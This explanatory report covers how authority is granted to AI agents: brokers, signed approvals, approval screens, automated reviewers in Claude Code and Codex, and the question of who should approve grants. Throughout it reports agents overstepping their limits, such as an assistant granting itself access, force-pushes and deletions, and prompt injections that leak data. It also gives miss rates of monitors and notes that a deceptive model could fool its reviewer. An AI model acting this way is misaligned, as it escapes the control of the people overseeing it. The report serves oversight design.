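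5. Software reads the provider's authenticated records to establish what the resource can actually do. If a relevant detail is missing, the software assumes the broadest possibility that the evidence allows, or rejects the resource.
6. The broker activates the resource only if it fits within the limits together with everything the agent has already acquired. The agent receives a reference to it but not the underlying credential.

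The $20 computer would fail at the last step. If a resource passes, the broker still checks every later use and issues a single-use permit.

Checking all the acquired resources together catches problems that separate checks would miss. A policy might let an agent hold either a key for reading sensitive data or a key for publishing, but not both. It might allow only one active worker, so an agent that opened four free accounts under different names could still activate only one worker. Grants from the same issuer for the same controlling party count towards shared limits while the same version of the policy applies, so opening a new grant doesn't reset those limits. This would also prevent the accidental reset in the bank-statement example.

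The broker tracks the status of the payment and the authority separately. If the agent gets a refund but the provider doesn't cancel the key, the money returns to the budget while the key still counts as active. Without this distinction, an agent could keep buying keys and getting refunds until it had dozens of active keys.

Zhu and Wang tested the rules on sequences of events covering five classes of resource. The system accepted all 20 harmless sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. A separate checker reached the same decisions and rejected all 89 records the researchers had tampered with. They also connected the process to Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container.

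The researchers chose these cases in advance, so the results are good evidence that the software implements their rules but weaker evidence of how it handles attackers who adapt to it. Client components from two existing coding agents, Codex and Gemini, also completed all 54 of their test calls. Those calls ran locally with fixed responses, so they tested whether the software would connect, not whether the agents would try to bypass the broker.

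Real providers may be harder to support, because their records have to show what a resource can do and the broker has to keep the raw credential away from the agent. Zhu and Wang audited 32 units of material from five outside sources and found that no single unit supplied everything needed for an activation decision. If a provider gives the key directly to the agent and offers no way to put a gateway in front of it, Zhu and Wang's design does not allow activation.

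The protection also works only if every acquisition goes through the broker. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, agents had open internet access, and one set up accounts that later agents reused. A broker would not have quarantined those accounts if the agents could sign up for them directly. The company would also have to block direct sign-ups at the network and deny the agent any email address or payment card it could use to register elsewhere.

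## How reliable is an approval?

A decision to widen a grant must depend on something the agent can't produce or alter, and most designs meet this condition by asking a person to click "yes". Suppose the financial controller approves the invoice agent's request to read bank statements. Her approval protects the company only if it came from her, if she saw what it would allow, and if the agent does only what she saw. Software can prove that she answered and that the action matches her answer, and it can show her the right facts, but it can't ensure that she reads them.

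### Proof that a person answered

In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, describes a test of an office assistant whose job was to file access requests. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was away and that the deadline was the next day. The assistant then tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had told it to. Such an agent might also press an approval button if it can reach one. An agent that operates a user's browser often can, because it works inside the user's logged-in session.

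Vuppala thinks a logged-in session may be enough proof for a routine request. For a riskier one, he wants something the agent cannot produce, such as a passkey or a face scan that checks for a live person. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone, a computer or a small hardware device. The device uses the key to sign a message only after the owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face or a PIN, so an agent can request a signature but can't supply the owner's fingerprint.

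### Binding the answer to one operation

A signature is of little use if the agent can attach it to a different action. Yu, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *SUDP*, propose a protocol in which a person signs one exact operation and the agent never holds the credential. If the invoice agent needed an exception to post a $700 entry, the process would be roughly this:

1. The agent writes its request to the accounting system as usual, with a reference where the credential would go.
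2. A separate program, the custodian, keeps the credential in encrypted form. It converts the request into a standard description, which gives the action, its details, an expiry time and the number of times the custodian may carry it out.
3. The custodian adds a random value that works only once and sends both to the controller's phone.
4. Trusted software on the phone displays the description, so the agent cannot alter what she reads.
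5. She approves with her passkey. The phone signs a digest of the operation and, in the same step, derives a key that the custodian needs to unlock the credential.
6. The custodian recomputes the digest from the description it received and checks the signature. If they match, it makes the call and returns only the result to the agent.

With o for the description, r for the random value and H for the hash function SHA-256, the phone signs

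```
β = H(label ‖ r ‖ H(o))
```

where ‖ means joining the pieces together and the label is a fixed text that stops anyone from reusing the signature for another purpose. If somebody changes $700 to $7,000 after the controller has signed, H(o) changes and the signature no longer matches. A second attempt to redeem the same approval fails because the custodian has already used up r.

Yu and colleagues prove that the protocol has these properties under standard cryptographic assumptions, provided that the description includes every detail that affects what happens and the phone displays all of it. If the description left out which ledger the entry goes to, the agent could choose the ledger after she had signed. The protocol will also carry out a harmful operation if the phone displays it correctly and she approves it.

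The signature fixes what the request says, but the facts behind it may change, so software should recheck them just before acting, as it should for a queued ledger entry. In the design in UT Austin's slides, any change in those facts requires a new approval request. Each approval lasts 15 minutes and can be used only once, and an approver's absence never counts as consent. The design is for teaching, and the slides report no tests of it.

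### What the screen shows

An approval request can describe an action exactly and still omit what the user needs to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A planted instruction in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has already approved the auditor and the email tool, and the file name is ordinary. She could sign the request with a passkey and still release the invoice rows she meant to withhold.

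The study compared four approval screens. Each of 80 volunteers used one of them to judge 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
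| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer read on the last screen that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. She had to decide for herself whether this broke her instructions. She could open the logged events behind this statement, and the tool, file and recipient came from a record of the agent's calls, not from its description of them. Otherwise a persuasive agent, or whoever has misled it, could write the text on which the approver relies. McGuinness's rule that a server must display the agent's wording separately from the derived permissions guards against the same danger.

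Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the summary sentence is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 with either screen.

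The participants were probably more suspicious than a clerk at work would be, because half of the requests they saw were unsafe. Even with the best screen, they still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. They found the two fuller screens much more demanding than the short description.

The sentence also depends on software that traces where a file's contents came from. In a separate test without people, Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations. A violation that the monitor misses would not appear in the summary.

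### How people answer real prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. Most of the commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them, and neither figure proves that people are careless. How people respond to commands they ought to refuse is more informative.

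Anthropic tested whether people refuse dangerous commands when asked for approval. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

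The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, so a developer responsible for a live database might well read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that the result favours. But the gap is very large, and fatigue explains only part of it, since the testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Fewer prompts would help, but apparently not enough to make this kind of prompt reliable.

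People take some approval requests more seriously than others. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to run a single action. Plans may get more attention because they come up less often and concern something the user cares about. But people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch a danger.

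Many users avoid permission prompts altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and in others users rely on approvals saved from earlier tasks. A company that adds prompts may therefore reduce the amount of review.

### Turning answers into narrower rules

Another approach is to ask a more specific question and reuse the answer. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that sits between an agent and its tools. If an agent tries to search a sales folder for a price, an ordinary prompt offers to allow the search tool once or always, and "always" would also cover a search of the user's whole home directory. ConLeash offers narrower choices, such as this file only or anything in the sales folder, and stores the user's choice as a rule.

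For each later call, a language model classifies where the data comes from, where it would go, how sensitive it is and what the call would change. Ordinary code then compares this classification with the stored rules, much as McGuinness's subset rule compares a token with a grant. If the call falls inside an approved boundary, it goes ahead. Otherwise, the system asks the user a new question. Users can also write bans in plain language, such as never sending files from outside the project to external recipients, and no later approval can override these bans.

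Li and colleagues tested ConLeash on 984 sequences of tool calls, generated by a model and reviewed by the researchers. It made the right decision at 98.2% of the 3,538 steps. A more realistic test used 50 recorded sessions from six developers, containing 291 calls that went beyond what the user had approved earlier. ConLeash caught 278 of these calls, while "always allow" caught none because it never prompts the user again.

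Claude Code's automatic reviewer caught six. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic built the reviewer to stop dangerous actions, whereas the test counted any action beyond the user's earlier approvals. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another, and the reviewer treated this as a normal local file operation. The low score still matters for authorisation records, because it indicates that a general check for danger doesn't enforce the limits of a particular grant.

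Li and colleagues also gave both kinds of prompt to 16 people. Before the study, only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to get rid of them. With ConLeash, people chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of decisions, against 13.3% with ordinary prompts, but each one applied only within a stated boundary. ConLeash let 41.9% of calls through without a prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred it. It also enforced 45 of the 48 bans participants wrote. The other three, such as "don't touch my photos", were too vague to translate.

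The user study is good evidence that people will use narrower permissions when a screen offers them. It did not measure whether they refused dangerous requests more often, and someone who wants to dismiss a prompt can still pick the widest option. ConLeash also can't express a time limit such as "for today". Its comparison is exact, but the model may classify a call wrongly. Classification took 4.69 seconds per call in the tests.

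### A second model as the approver

Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second model answer most of the approval prompts in their coding agents. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026.

In Claude Code, read-only tools and edits inside the project folder skip the review. Most other actions go to the reviewer, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue the reviewer into a bad decision, and removes tool results because planted instructions usually arrive in them. As a result, if the agent tries to cancel job "abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

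The review has two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides. A blocked agent gets the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code brings in the user.

OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a separate agent now decides these requests. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions need review. The reviewer approves 713 and refuses seven, and Codex stops to ask the user in only three cases. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context, and may approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised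 it clearly enough. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls the feature "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because it doesn't add folders that Codex may write to or switch on network access, so the agent's standing scope stays the same.

The two companies published these results in their first accounts of the systems.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate actions blocked | 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls | About 0.9% of requests that users had approved |
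| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |
| Attempts to leak data missed | 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic cases | No separate figure |
| Actions caused by planted instructions missed | No separate figure | 0.7% of synthetic cases |

In an overeager action, the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. These actions are the most relevant here, and the figures for them are the least certain. Anthropic's 17% is about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. OpenAI's cases were artificial, so the table doesn't show which reviewer is better. The 0.9% may also overstate OpenAI's false refusals, because users approve so much that some of the refusals counted as false were probably right.

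When Anthropic's reviewer wrongly approved an action, it had usually identified the danger but mistaken a general request for consent to that specific action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent might respond with a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

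Checking against an authorisation record doesn't require inferring consent from a conversation. Giving the reviewer the record as well might reduce these errors, but neither company's tests included this.

Unclear requests seem to make the problem much worse. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a stress test built around ambiguous requests. Claude Code's reviewer missed 81.0% of the 142 actions that exceeded the user's authority and blocked 19.8% of the 111 that were within it. Some of the missed actions were edits that never go to the reviewer, but even in the category of actions that does, it missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the user's authority. The test used Sonnet 4.6, an older model, and a model made the first judgement of what each user had authorised. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent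 Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some escalations when the prompts were deliberately ambiguous.

By August 2026 Anthropic had strengthened its reviewer, and its miss rate on synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had fallen from 12% to 7%. In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models with the reviewer switched on. This is weak evidence for the reviewer, because the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks: with the permission checks off, only 0.09% succeeded on average. The same attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer and 19.03% without it. OpenAI has since released a newer version of that reviewer.

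Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Neither company claims its reviewer is a guarantee. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead the company's reviewer into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model hiding its intentions could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

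### One broad approval or many small ones

Approving the whole invoice job at the start takes a few minutes and lets the controller consider the entire task before a long run of prompts has worn down her attention. But she has to decide before anyone knows what the agent will find, and a mistake applies to everything that follows. If she overlooks the missing date limit on ledger entries, no entry the agent posts will be subject to one.

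If she approves each entry separately, she sees the real amounts and invoices. But the figures from Anthropic's testers suggest that she would stop noticing bad entries long before the five-hundredth. She might also miss a pattern, because each of twenty $500 corrections can look reasonable on its own.

SUDP offers options in between. A person can sign an ordered list of operations in one decision, so the controller could approve forty corrections together and see their total. A person can also give a standing approval for repeated low-risk actions, such as reading an inbox. It is not known whether people read a list of forty entries properly, and Yu and colleagues leave open how much of a burden approvals are under realistic workloads. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* points out that a reusable rule requiring the agent to ask for approval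 doesn't reduce the number of decisions.

For a long job, the evidence favours one careful approval of the scope, with further approval needed only when the agent has to go outside that scope or do something it cannot undo. This is an inference from studies of separate parts of this approach, and a direct trial could prove it wrong.

### Which actions to keep for a person

UT Austin's slides sort actions by their consequences. An agent may read files and make reversible local edits without asking, but it notifies someone when it creates a shared draft. Emails, grades and software releases need a person's approval of the exact action. Deleting data or replacing a master key needs two people or an emergency procedure with stronger checks.

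The test results support part of this ranking. Automatic reviewers are weakest at deciding whether a vague request covers a specific drastic act, so mass deletions, overwritten histories and changes to live systems are good candidates for human review. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. For the invoice agent, a person would also review changes to a supplier's bank details. The same would go for any increase in the ceiling, because an automatic reviewer that infers too much consent from a conversation should not be able to enlarge the grant.

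Adding a human reviewer does little good if that person approves requests without checking them. In Anthropic's study, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the automatic reviewer had missed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would still have run. When an approval is reserved for a person, that person therefore needs the fuller kind of screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, and few enough requests to have half a minute for each.

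Nobody should be able to approve certain actions while the job is running. Claude Code's automatic mode now has a category for such actions, which includes sending secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of them has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.

There is little evidence outside coding. The studies of Claude Code and Codex involved developers or people doing coding tasks, and the procurement requests in Hossain and colleagues' study were simulated. None of these studies tested whether a passkey makes people read more carefully or becomes another habit, or whether two approvers catch more problems than one does when each may assume the other has checked. None followed an experienced accountant approving payments from her own company's account over several months, the case that matters most for the invoice agent.

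## Should the user, the operator or an independent party approve?

In McGuinness's invoice record, the employee who wants the reconciliation also approves it. This is quick, but an employee who was stealing from the company could authorise an agent to post adjustments that hide the theft. If those adjustments fell within the grant, a check against the record would let them through.

Accountants use separation of duties, which means that no one person controls every step of a transaction. For example, the clerk who requests a payment does not approve it. An agent's grant could be approved by the user, the operator, the owner of the resource the agent would use, or an independent party. The agent can't approve its own grant, because that would be no check on its mistakes.

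### The user knows the purpose

The user knows what result she wants, and the agent acts on authority she has delegated. If the invoice agent asks to read bank statements, the clerk using it can judge whether one disputed payment justifies that access. Her approval also connects the agent's actions to somebody who can answer for them. Bucci's *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a draft report for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, points out that nobody can penalise an agent, only the person or institution behind it. For a private task, such as booking a holiday with her own money, the user seems to be the only person who should decide.

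The clerk's main weakness as an approver is that she may not understand the systems. Some services read only OAuth's short scope labels, which can't specify a limit on each entry. If the accounting system worked this way, the agent could post a $5,000 entry even if the clerk had approved a limit of $500. McGuinness forbids approval screens from implying that a limit applies when nothing enforces it. He also recommends telling the approver which limits the company's systems do enforce, though the clerk still has to trust that the company is telling her the truth.

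The user may also fall ill or become unreachable during a long job. Bucci wants systems to track whether she can still direct the agent, and distinguishes five conditions.

| Condition of the user | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Present and capable | Follow her current instructions |
| Away for a limited time | Continue within what she has already approved |
| Present but impaired | Take only the actions she approved in advance for this condition; hold any new instructions |
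| Unresponsive | Act under a person she named beforehand |
| Permanently incapacitated | Act under whoever now holds legal authority, guided by her earlier wishes |

Somebody has to decide which row applies. Bucci suggests using signals such as how quickly the user responds and whether her behaviour has changed, but leaves open who would have the authority to decide. Such a system would have to monitor the user closely, and whoever ran it could lock a healthy person out of her own affairs by classing her as impaired. For the invoice job, the company could get most of the benefit by naming a deputy for the clerk before the work starts.

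### The operator knows the systems

The operator's staff know what each permission allows and can compare requests from hundreds of agents, and the company will usually be held responsible for any loss. When an administrator approves a job for an employee, McGuinness requires the server to confirm that the administrator is allowed to do so and the screen to name the employee. For high-risk powers, such as irreversible actions, the company must also set a minimum standard for how the approver logs in, which a task can raise but not lower.

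However, the operator gains when the agent finishes sooner, and it often runs the server that works out the scope, displays the approval screen and stores the record. A company in a hurry to close its quarterly accounts could loosen its own rules without anyone outside noticing. The conflict of interest is greater when the operator is an outside supplier, which may earn money from each completed task while its customer bears the cost of wrong entries.

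A company can reduce this conflict by dividing the work between two of its own teams. McGuinness, in *Why a Mission Authority Server*, proposes keeping the record on a server separate from those that issue credentials. The staff who manage logins would run the authorisation server, and the staff responsible for policy and audit would run the new one. A grant would come into force like this:

1. The agent submits its task to the authorisation server, as in the basic design.
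2. The authorisation server forwards the task to the Mission Authority Server, with evidence of who the user is.
3. The Mission Authority Server works out the scope and writes the text that the user must approve.
4. The user reads it on a screen run by either server and accepts.
5. The Mission Authority Server confirms that the scope has not changed since it wrote the text. It then activates the grant and records which servers may issue credentials for it.
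6. The authorisation server issues tokens only while the grant is active.

The policy team can't issue a token, and the login team can't create a grant. But the login team's server signs the tokens, so it could sign one without a grant, and an accounting system that checked only the signature would accept it. McGuinness therefore wants services to verify both the credential and the state of the grant. If the login team's server also displays the approval text, no hash can prove that the user saw it. The policy team can avoid this problem by running the approval screen itself.

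McGuinness proposes the extra server mainly because a company may have several authorisation servers, or use both OAuth and AAuth, and want one record for each task. He says a company that uses only one protocol doesn't need the extra server. He seems to undervalue the separation, which could protect any company against a careless administrator or a compromised login server. It would do much less against senior managers who decide to hurry, since both teams report to them. The proposal's technical details, such as endpoint names, are still unsettled.

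### The resource owner knows what is at stake

The owner of a resource may be neither the user nor the person who approved the job. Suppose the invoice agent works for head office, but one of its corrections belongs in the ledger of a subsidiary whose controller has already closed September's accounts. The correction is for $480, so it falls within the agent's grant. The clerk at head office may not know that reopening September would mean reissuing a report to the bank, but the controller does.

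Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, propose a way for the service that holds the ledger to demand approval for this one entry. It is an individual Internet-Draft, first published in June. In the invoice job, it would work like this:

1. The agent sends the entry to the accounting system with its ordinary token.
2. The accounting system returns a signed challenge instead of posting the entry. The challenge describes the operation, explains why it needs approval, gives it a transaction number and names the authorisation server that must decide.
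3. The agent passes the challenge, unchanged, to the client, which in this draft is separate software that deals with the authorisation server. The client checks the signature and may show the challenge to the user, who can drop the request at this point.
4. The authorisation server checks the challenge and chooses the approving party under its own policy. Here that would be the subsidiary's controller.
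5. If she approves, the server issues a token for that operation with the same transaction number. The server may narrow what the accounting system asked for but may not broaden it.
6. The agent sends the entry again with the new token. The accounting system checks that the token matches the challenge, and for high-impact operations it should accept each token only once.

The accounting system decides when to ask for approval and which server to trust, so a careless operator can't skip this approval by changing its own harness. However, the draft does not guarantee that a person decides, because a policy program can also be the approving party. The time limits may also be too short. In the published example, a challenge lasts five minutes and the resulting token lasts two, so a controller who was asleep could miss the request, but a company could set longer limits.

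The controller's main weakness is that she doesn't know the task. The accounting system writes the explanation she reads, and its records show that September is closed but not why the agent requested the change. The agent could tell her, but Rosomakho and colleagues forbid the server to base its decision on an unprotected description from the agent. This stops a misled agent from persuading her to approve, but it may also hide the best reason for approving. She could ask the clerk, or the accounting system could link the request to the invoice.

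She also gains nothing from the reconciliation, so she may find it easier to refuse. And if the accounting system required approval for every entry, people would again face a stream of prompts and stop reading them.

A company that used challenges together with McGuinness's record would need a rule for operations that are approved but exceed the grant, such as a $700 entry. The safest rule is to allow an operation only if the grant covers it and the controller approves it. The controller could then veto an entry that the grant allows but could not enlarge the grant by herself.

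### How AAuth divides the decision

Hardt's exploratory draft of April 2026 is meant to combine knowledge of the task with knowledge of the resource. A server called the Mission Authority approves the agent's proposal, either on its own or after asking a person. The agent also requests all its tokens from this server. McGuinness's later Mission Authority Server is a different server and issues no tokens.

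When the agent wants to use a resource protected by another organisation's server, the Mission Authority forwards the request to that server, which returns a token containing a risk assessment. In Hardt's example, the server rates a request as high risk because it is a bulk export of data and the agent has never used the resource. The Mission Authority compares this assessment with the mission and adds its own signature if it approves the request. Whoever receives the token checks both signatures, so neither server can authorise the access alone.

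By August, Hardt had divided the decisions among four parties. An agent provider vouches for the agent, a person server represents the user, an access server applies the resource owner's policy, and the resource makes its own checks. Each can refuse, and can do so again when a token expires.

However, Hardt lets one organisation perform several of these roles. A company might operate the agent provider, the person server and the access server for its own staff. If one server acts for both the user and the resource owner, the exchange between the two roles becomes a single internal evaluation. In the April draft, the second signature also disappears in that case. An auditor therefore needs to know who runs each server before counting the roles as independent checks.

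### An independent party has less to gain

An independent approver has no deadline that depends on the agent's work and can't profit from its speed. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Erik P's individual response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, compares checks on agents with the checks on a cash machine withdrawal. A Citibank customer can withdraw $200 from a Bank of America machine on a Saturday because separate authorities each verify something at that moment, such as her identity or the state of her account. The banks settle on Monday, using the record of the withdrawal.

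The banks verify only narrow facts and don't consider whether the customer ought to spend the money. An outside service could make similarly narrow checks for the invoice agent, confirming that the grant is active, the clerk still works for the company and the running total is below its limit. Software can make these checks in a fraction of a second.

A request to widen the grant is harder to assess, because the approver has to judge whether the task needs bank statements. An outsider would have to learn about the job first, which takes time and may mean reading confidential records. A service with staff on duty all night might answer a 2 a.m. request sooner than the clerk would, but its staff would know much less about what they were approving.

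An approver with no stake in the job may also judge badly. It has a reason to refuse too often if it suffers when something goes wrong but not when work stalls, and a reason to approve if the operator pays it and can replace it.

An independent approver would also attract attackers. Hardt warns that the Mission Authority is a high-value target because it sees every authorisation decision in a mission. An approver that served hundreds of companies would be even more valuable, since one break-in could let an attacker approve grants at all of them. A company can limit the damage by setting its own ceiling and giving the independent approver only the power to refuse. An attacker who took over the approver could then stop the company's agents but could not give them new permissions.

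### Would an outsider catch the operator's mistake?

In the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests of July 2026, some agents acted against real people and organisations. The institute was the operator, and it gave the agents wider internet access than they needed and misconfigured some of their prompts. It is a government body with no product to sell, so removing the commercial motive does not prevent this sort of error.

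An outside approver might have caught the problem, depending on what she saw. She would probably have signed a form saying that the agents needed the internet to download tools, because that sounds reasonable. If she had instead seen the network rule, which allowed connections to any site, she could have asked why an agent that needed to download tools should also be able to post messages. She would not have needed much experience with agents to ask this.

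She would have been less likely to find a mistake in the prompts, because she would have needed to know what each one was meant to say, and the staff who knew this had missed it. She would probably also have shared the institute's belief that nobody needed to tell the agents to leave outsiders alone.

In a 2026 submission to NIST, the US standards agency, Erik P proposes tying each approval to a fingerprint of the agent's configuration, including its model, tools and settings. If the configuration changes, the enforcement point refuses to act. This would catch a mistake made between approval and the start of work, but not one already in the approved configuration, because the fingerprint would still match.

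An outsider could do more by testing the configuration than by reading about it. Before the agents started, she could have tried to post a harmless message from the test machine to a site she controlled. If the message arrived, the network allowed more than the stated purpose required, whatever was written on the form. Software can repeat this test before every run, so an operator could use it without an outsider. The outsider would be useful for making sure that somebody ran the test and that work stopped if the message got through.

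### Auditing a company and approving its grants

Most outside oversight of this kind would examine a company's procedures. Erik P's proposal sorts deployments into three tiers. In the highest tier, which covers life safety, critical infrastructure and large-scale finance, the issuer of the agents' credentials may require a third-party assessment. The assessor would review the agent's setup and the company's controls but would not see individual grants before they took effect. Software would then check each action. The proposal has a single author and reports no trial of the scheme.

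An auditor can examine individual grants afterwards if the records still exist. McGuinness requires the server to keep each record after the grant ends, for a period the company declares. The company therefore chooses how long the evidence lasts, and an outside auditor might ask for a longer period.

Sampling works well for finding bad habits. If 2% of a company's grants are too wide, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them with probability

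```
1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64
```

If only one grant in 1,000 is dangerously wide, an audit that samples 50 grants has a 5% chance of including it. An audit can show that a company's approvers regularly overlook missing date limits, and the company can then change its approval screen. But it can't be relied on to stop a single grant that lets an agent empty a bank account, because the agent may use the grant before the audit.

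The auditor also depends on others for evidence, and an operator that holds the only copy of the records can leave out the embarrassing ones. Sending the auditor a copy of each approval as it is made would prevent this without slowing the agent. She could then notice a sudden run of wide grants within hours, but she could not refuse them unless the company gave her that power.

### Two approvers

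Dual control means that two people must agree before something happens. Saltzer and Schroeder included a version of it, separation of privilege, among their eight principles. They argued that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys, so one mistake or one dishonest person is not enough to open it.

McGuinness leaves dual control out of his draft because, he reasons, the number of approvers doesn't change what they approve. If five people accept the invoice grant instead of one, the authority set stays the same, and so do its hash and the agent's tokens. A company that wants a second approval can collect it separately and name one accountable person in the record.

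Naming only one approver keeps the draft simple and makes clear who is accountable for the grant. With two equal names on a record, each approver could blame the other. But when the second approval is kept outside the record, the authorisation server can't refuse to activate a grant that lacks it unless the company builds that check. An auditor who reads only the record can't tell whether a second person agreed. McGuinness's draft also leaves out why an administrator was entitled to approve for somebody else, so the auditor would have to look for that elsewhere too.

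How much a second approver adds depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. If each approves a request with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their decisions, the probability that both approve is

```
p² + ρ · p(1 − p)
```

With the approval rates for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between the two approvers | Unsafe requests that both approve | Legitimate requests that both approve |
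|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% | 79.7% |
| 1 (always agree) | 24.2% | 85.8% |

Nobody has measured the correlation for real approvers. Two clerks who share an office, a deadline and a screen are probably nearer the bottom row, where the second approval adds only delay. The clerk and the subsidiary's controller know and want different things, so they should be nearer the top. That is a good reason to choose the second approver for what she knows rather than just ask another member of the same team.

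Even two well-chosen approvers would refuse more legitimate requests than one would, so dual control makes most sense for a few decisions, such as raising a ceiling or giving an agent access to payroll. It offers no protection if the two approvers conspire.

### Why stopping should be easier than widening

Mistakenly widening an agent's authority can lose the company money it never recovers, while mistakenly stopping the agent usually only causes a delay. Stopping an agent also gives nobody new authority, so the company needs less assurance about the person who does it.

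McGuinness's draft reflects this difference. It requires a fresh approval to widen a grant, but a company must provide a way for the user, the approver or an administrator to revoke one, even if that person holds none of the grant's tokens. Suppose two people are each reachable 90% of the time, independently of each other. If either can stop the agent, at least one is reachable 99% of the time. If both must agree to widen the grant, both are reachable only 81% of the time. Waiting for both is tolerable when adding a permission but could be very damaging when the agent must be stopped in an emergency.

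Hardt's April sketch gives the user less power. It suggests that administrators could suspend or revoke a mission, while the user who started it could inspect it and mark it complete. A worried user could end the mission by marking it complete, but the log would record a success. It would be better to let the user pause the mission and say why.

The main objection is that making the agent easy to stop also makes its work easy to disrupt. A colleague with a grudge could halt the reconciliation on the last day of the quarter. An attacker could do the same by stealing the account of anyone who can stop the agent. Ordinary maintenance could also stop it by accident, so McGuinness forbids companies to treat the routine revocation of a token as the end of the whole grant unless they document that they do so.

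For some agents, stopping is dangerous. Erik P points out that a failed check must not cause a machine to shut down in an uncontrolled way. He would cut power to dangerous movements but keep the machine's sensors and communications running. An agent containing a break-in presents a different problem, because the intruder is the person who most wants it to stop.

A company can answer much of this objection by separating a pause from a permanent end. Several people could be allowed to pause the invoice agent for up to four hours if they give their name and a reason. A second pause by the same person could need a manager's agreement, and only the approver or an administrator could end the grant. Resuming the agent would restore its authority, so only someone entitled to approve the job should be able to do it, whoever paused it. A person with one stolen account could then delay the reconciliation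 by an afternoon, which most finance departments could tolerate. For the agent fighting a break-in, even a pause should need stronger proof of identity.

McGuinness's core draft has no way to pause an authorisation, so a company would need his companion draft or a separate switch at the enforcement point. Without one of these, every false alarm would require a new approval, and people might hesitate to use their power to stop an agent.

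### Who may do what in each design

The four proposals divide the powers as follows, though Hardt's list of administrative powers is only an illustration.

| Power | Mission draft for OAuth | AAuth Mission, April 2026 | Mission Authority Server | Transaction challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | One accountable approver, who may be the user or an administrator | The Mission Authority, which may ask a person | The user consents; the server activates the grant | A party chosen by the authorisation server, for one operation |
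| Narrow | The authorisation server, when it issues a token | The Mission Authority may add limits when it approves | Servers that issue credentials, under rules set for each type of authority | The authorisation server, before it issues the token |
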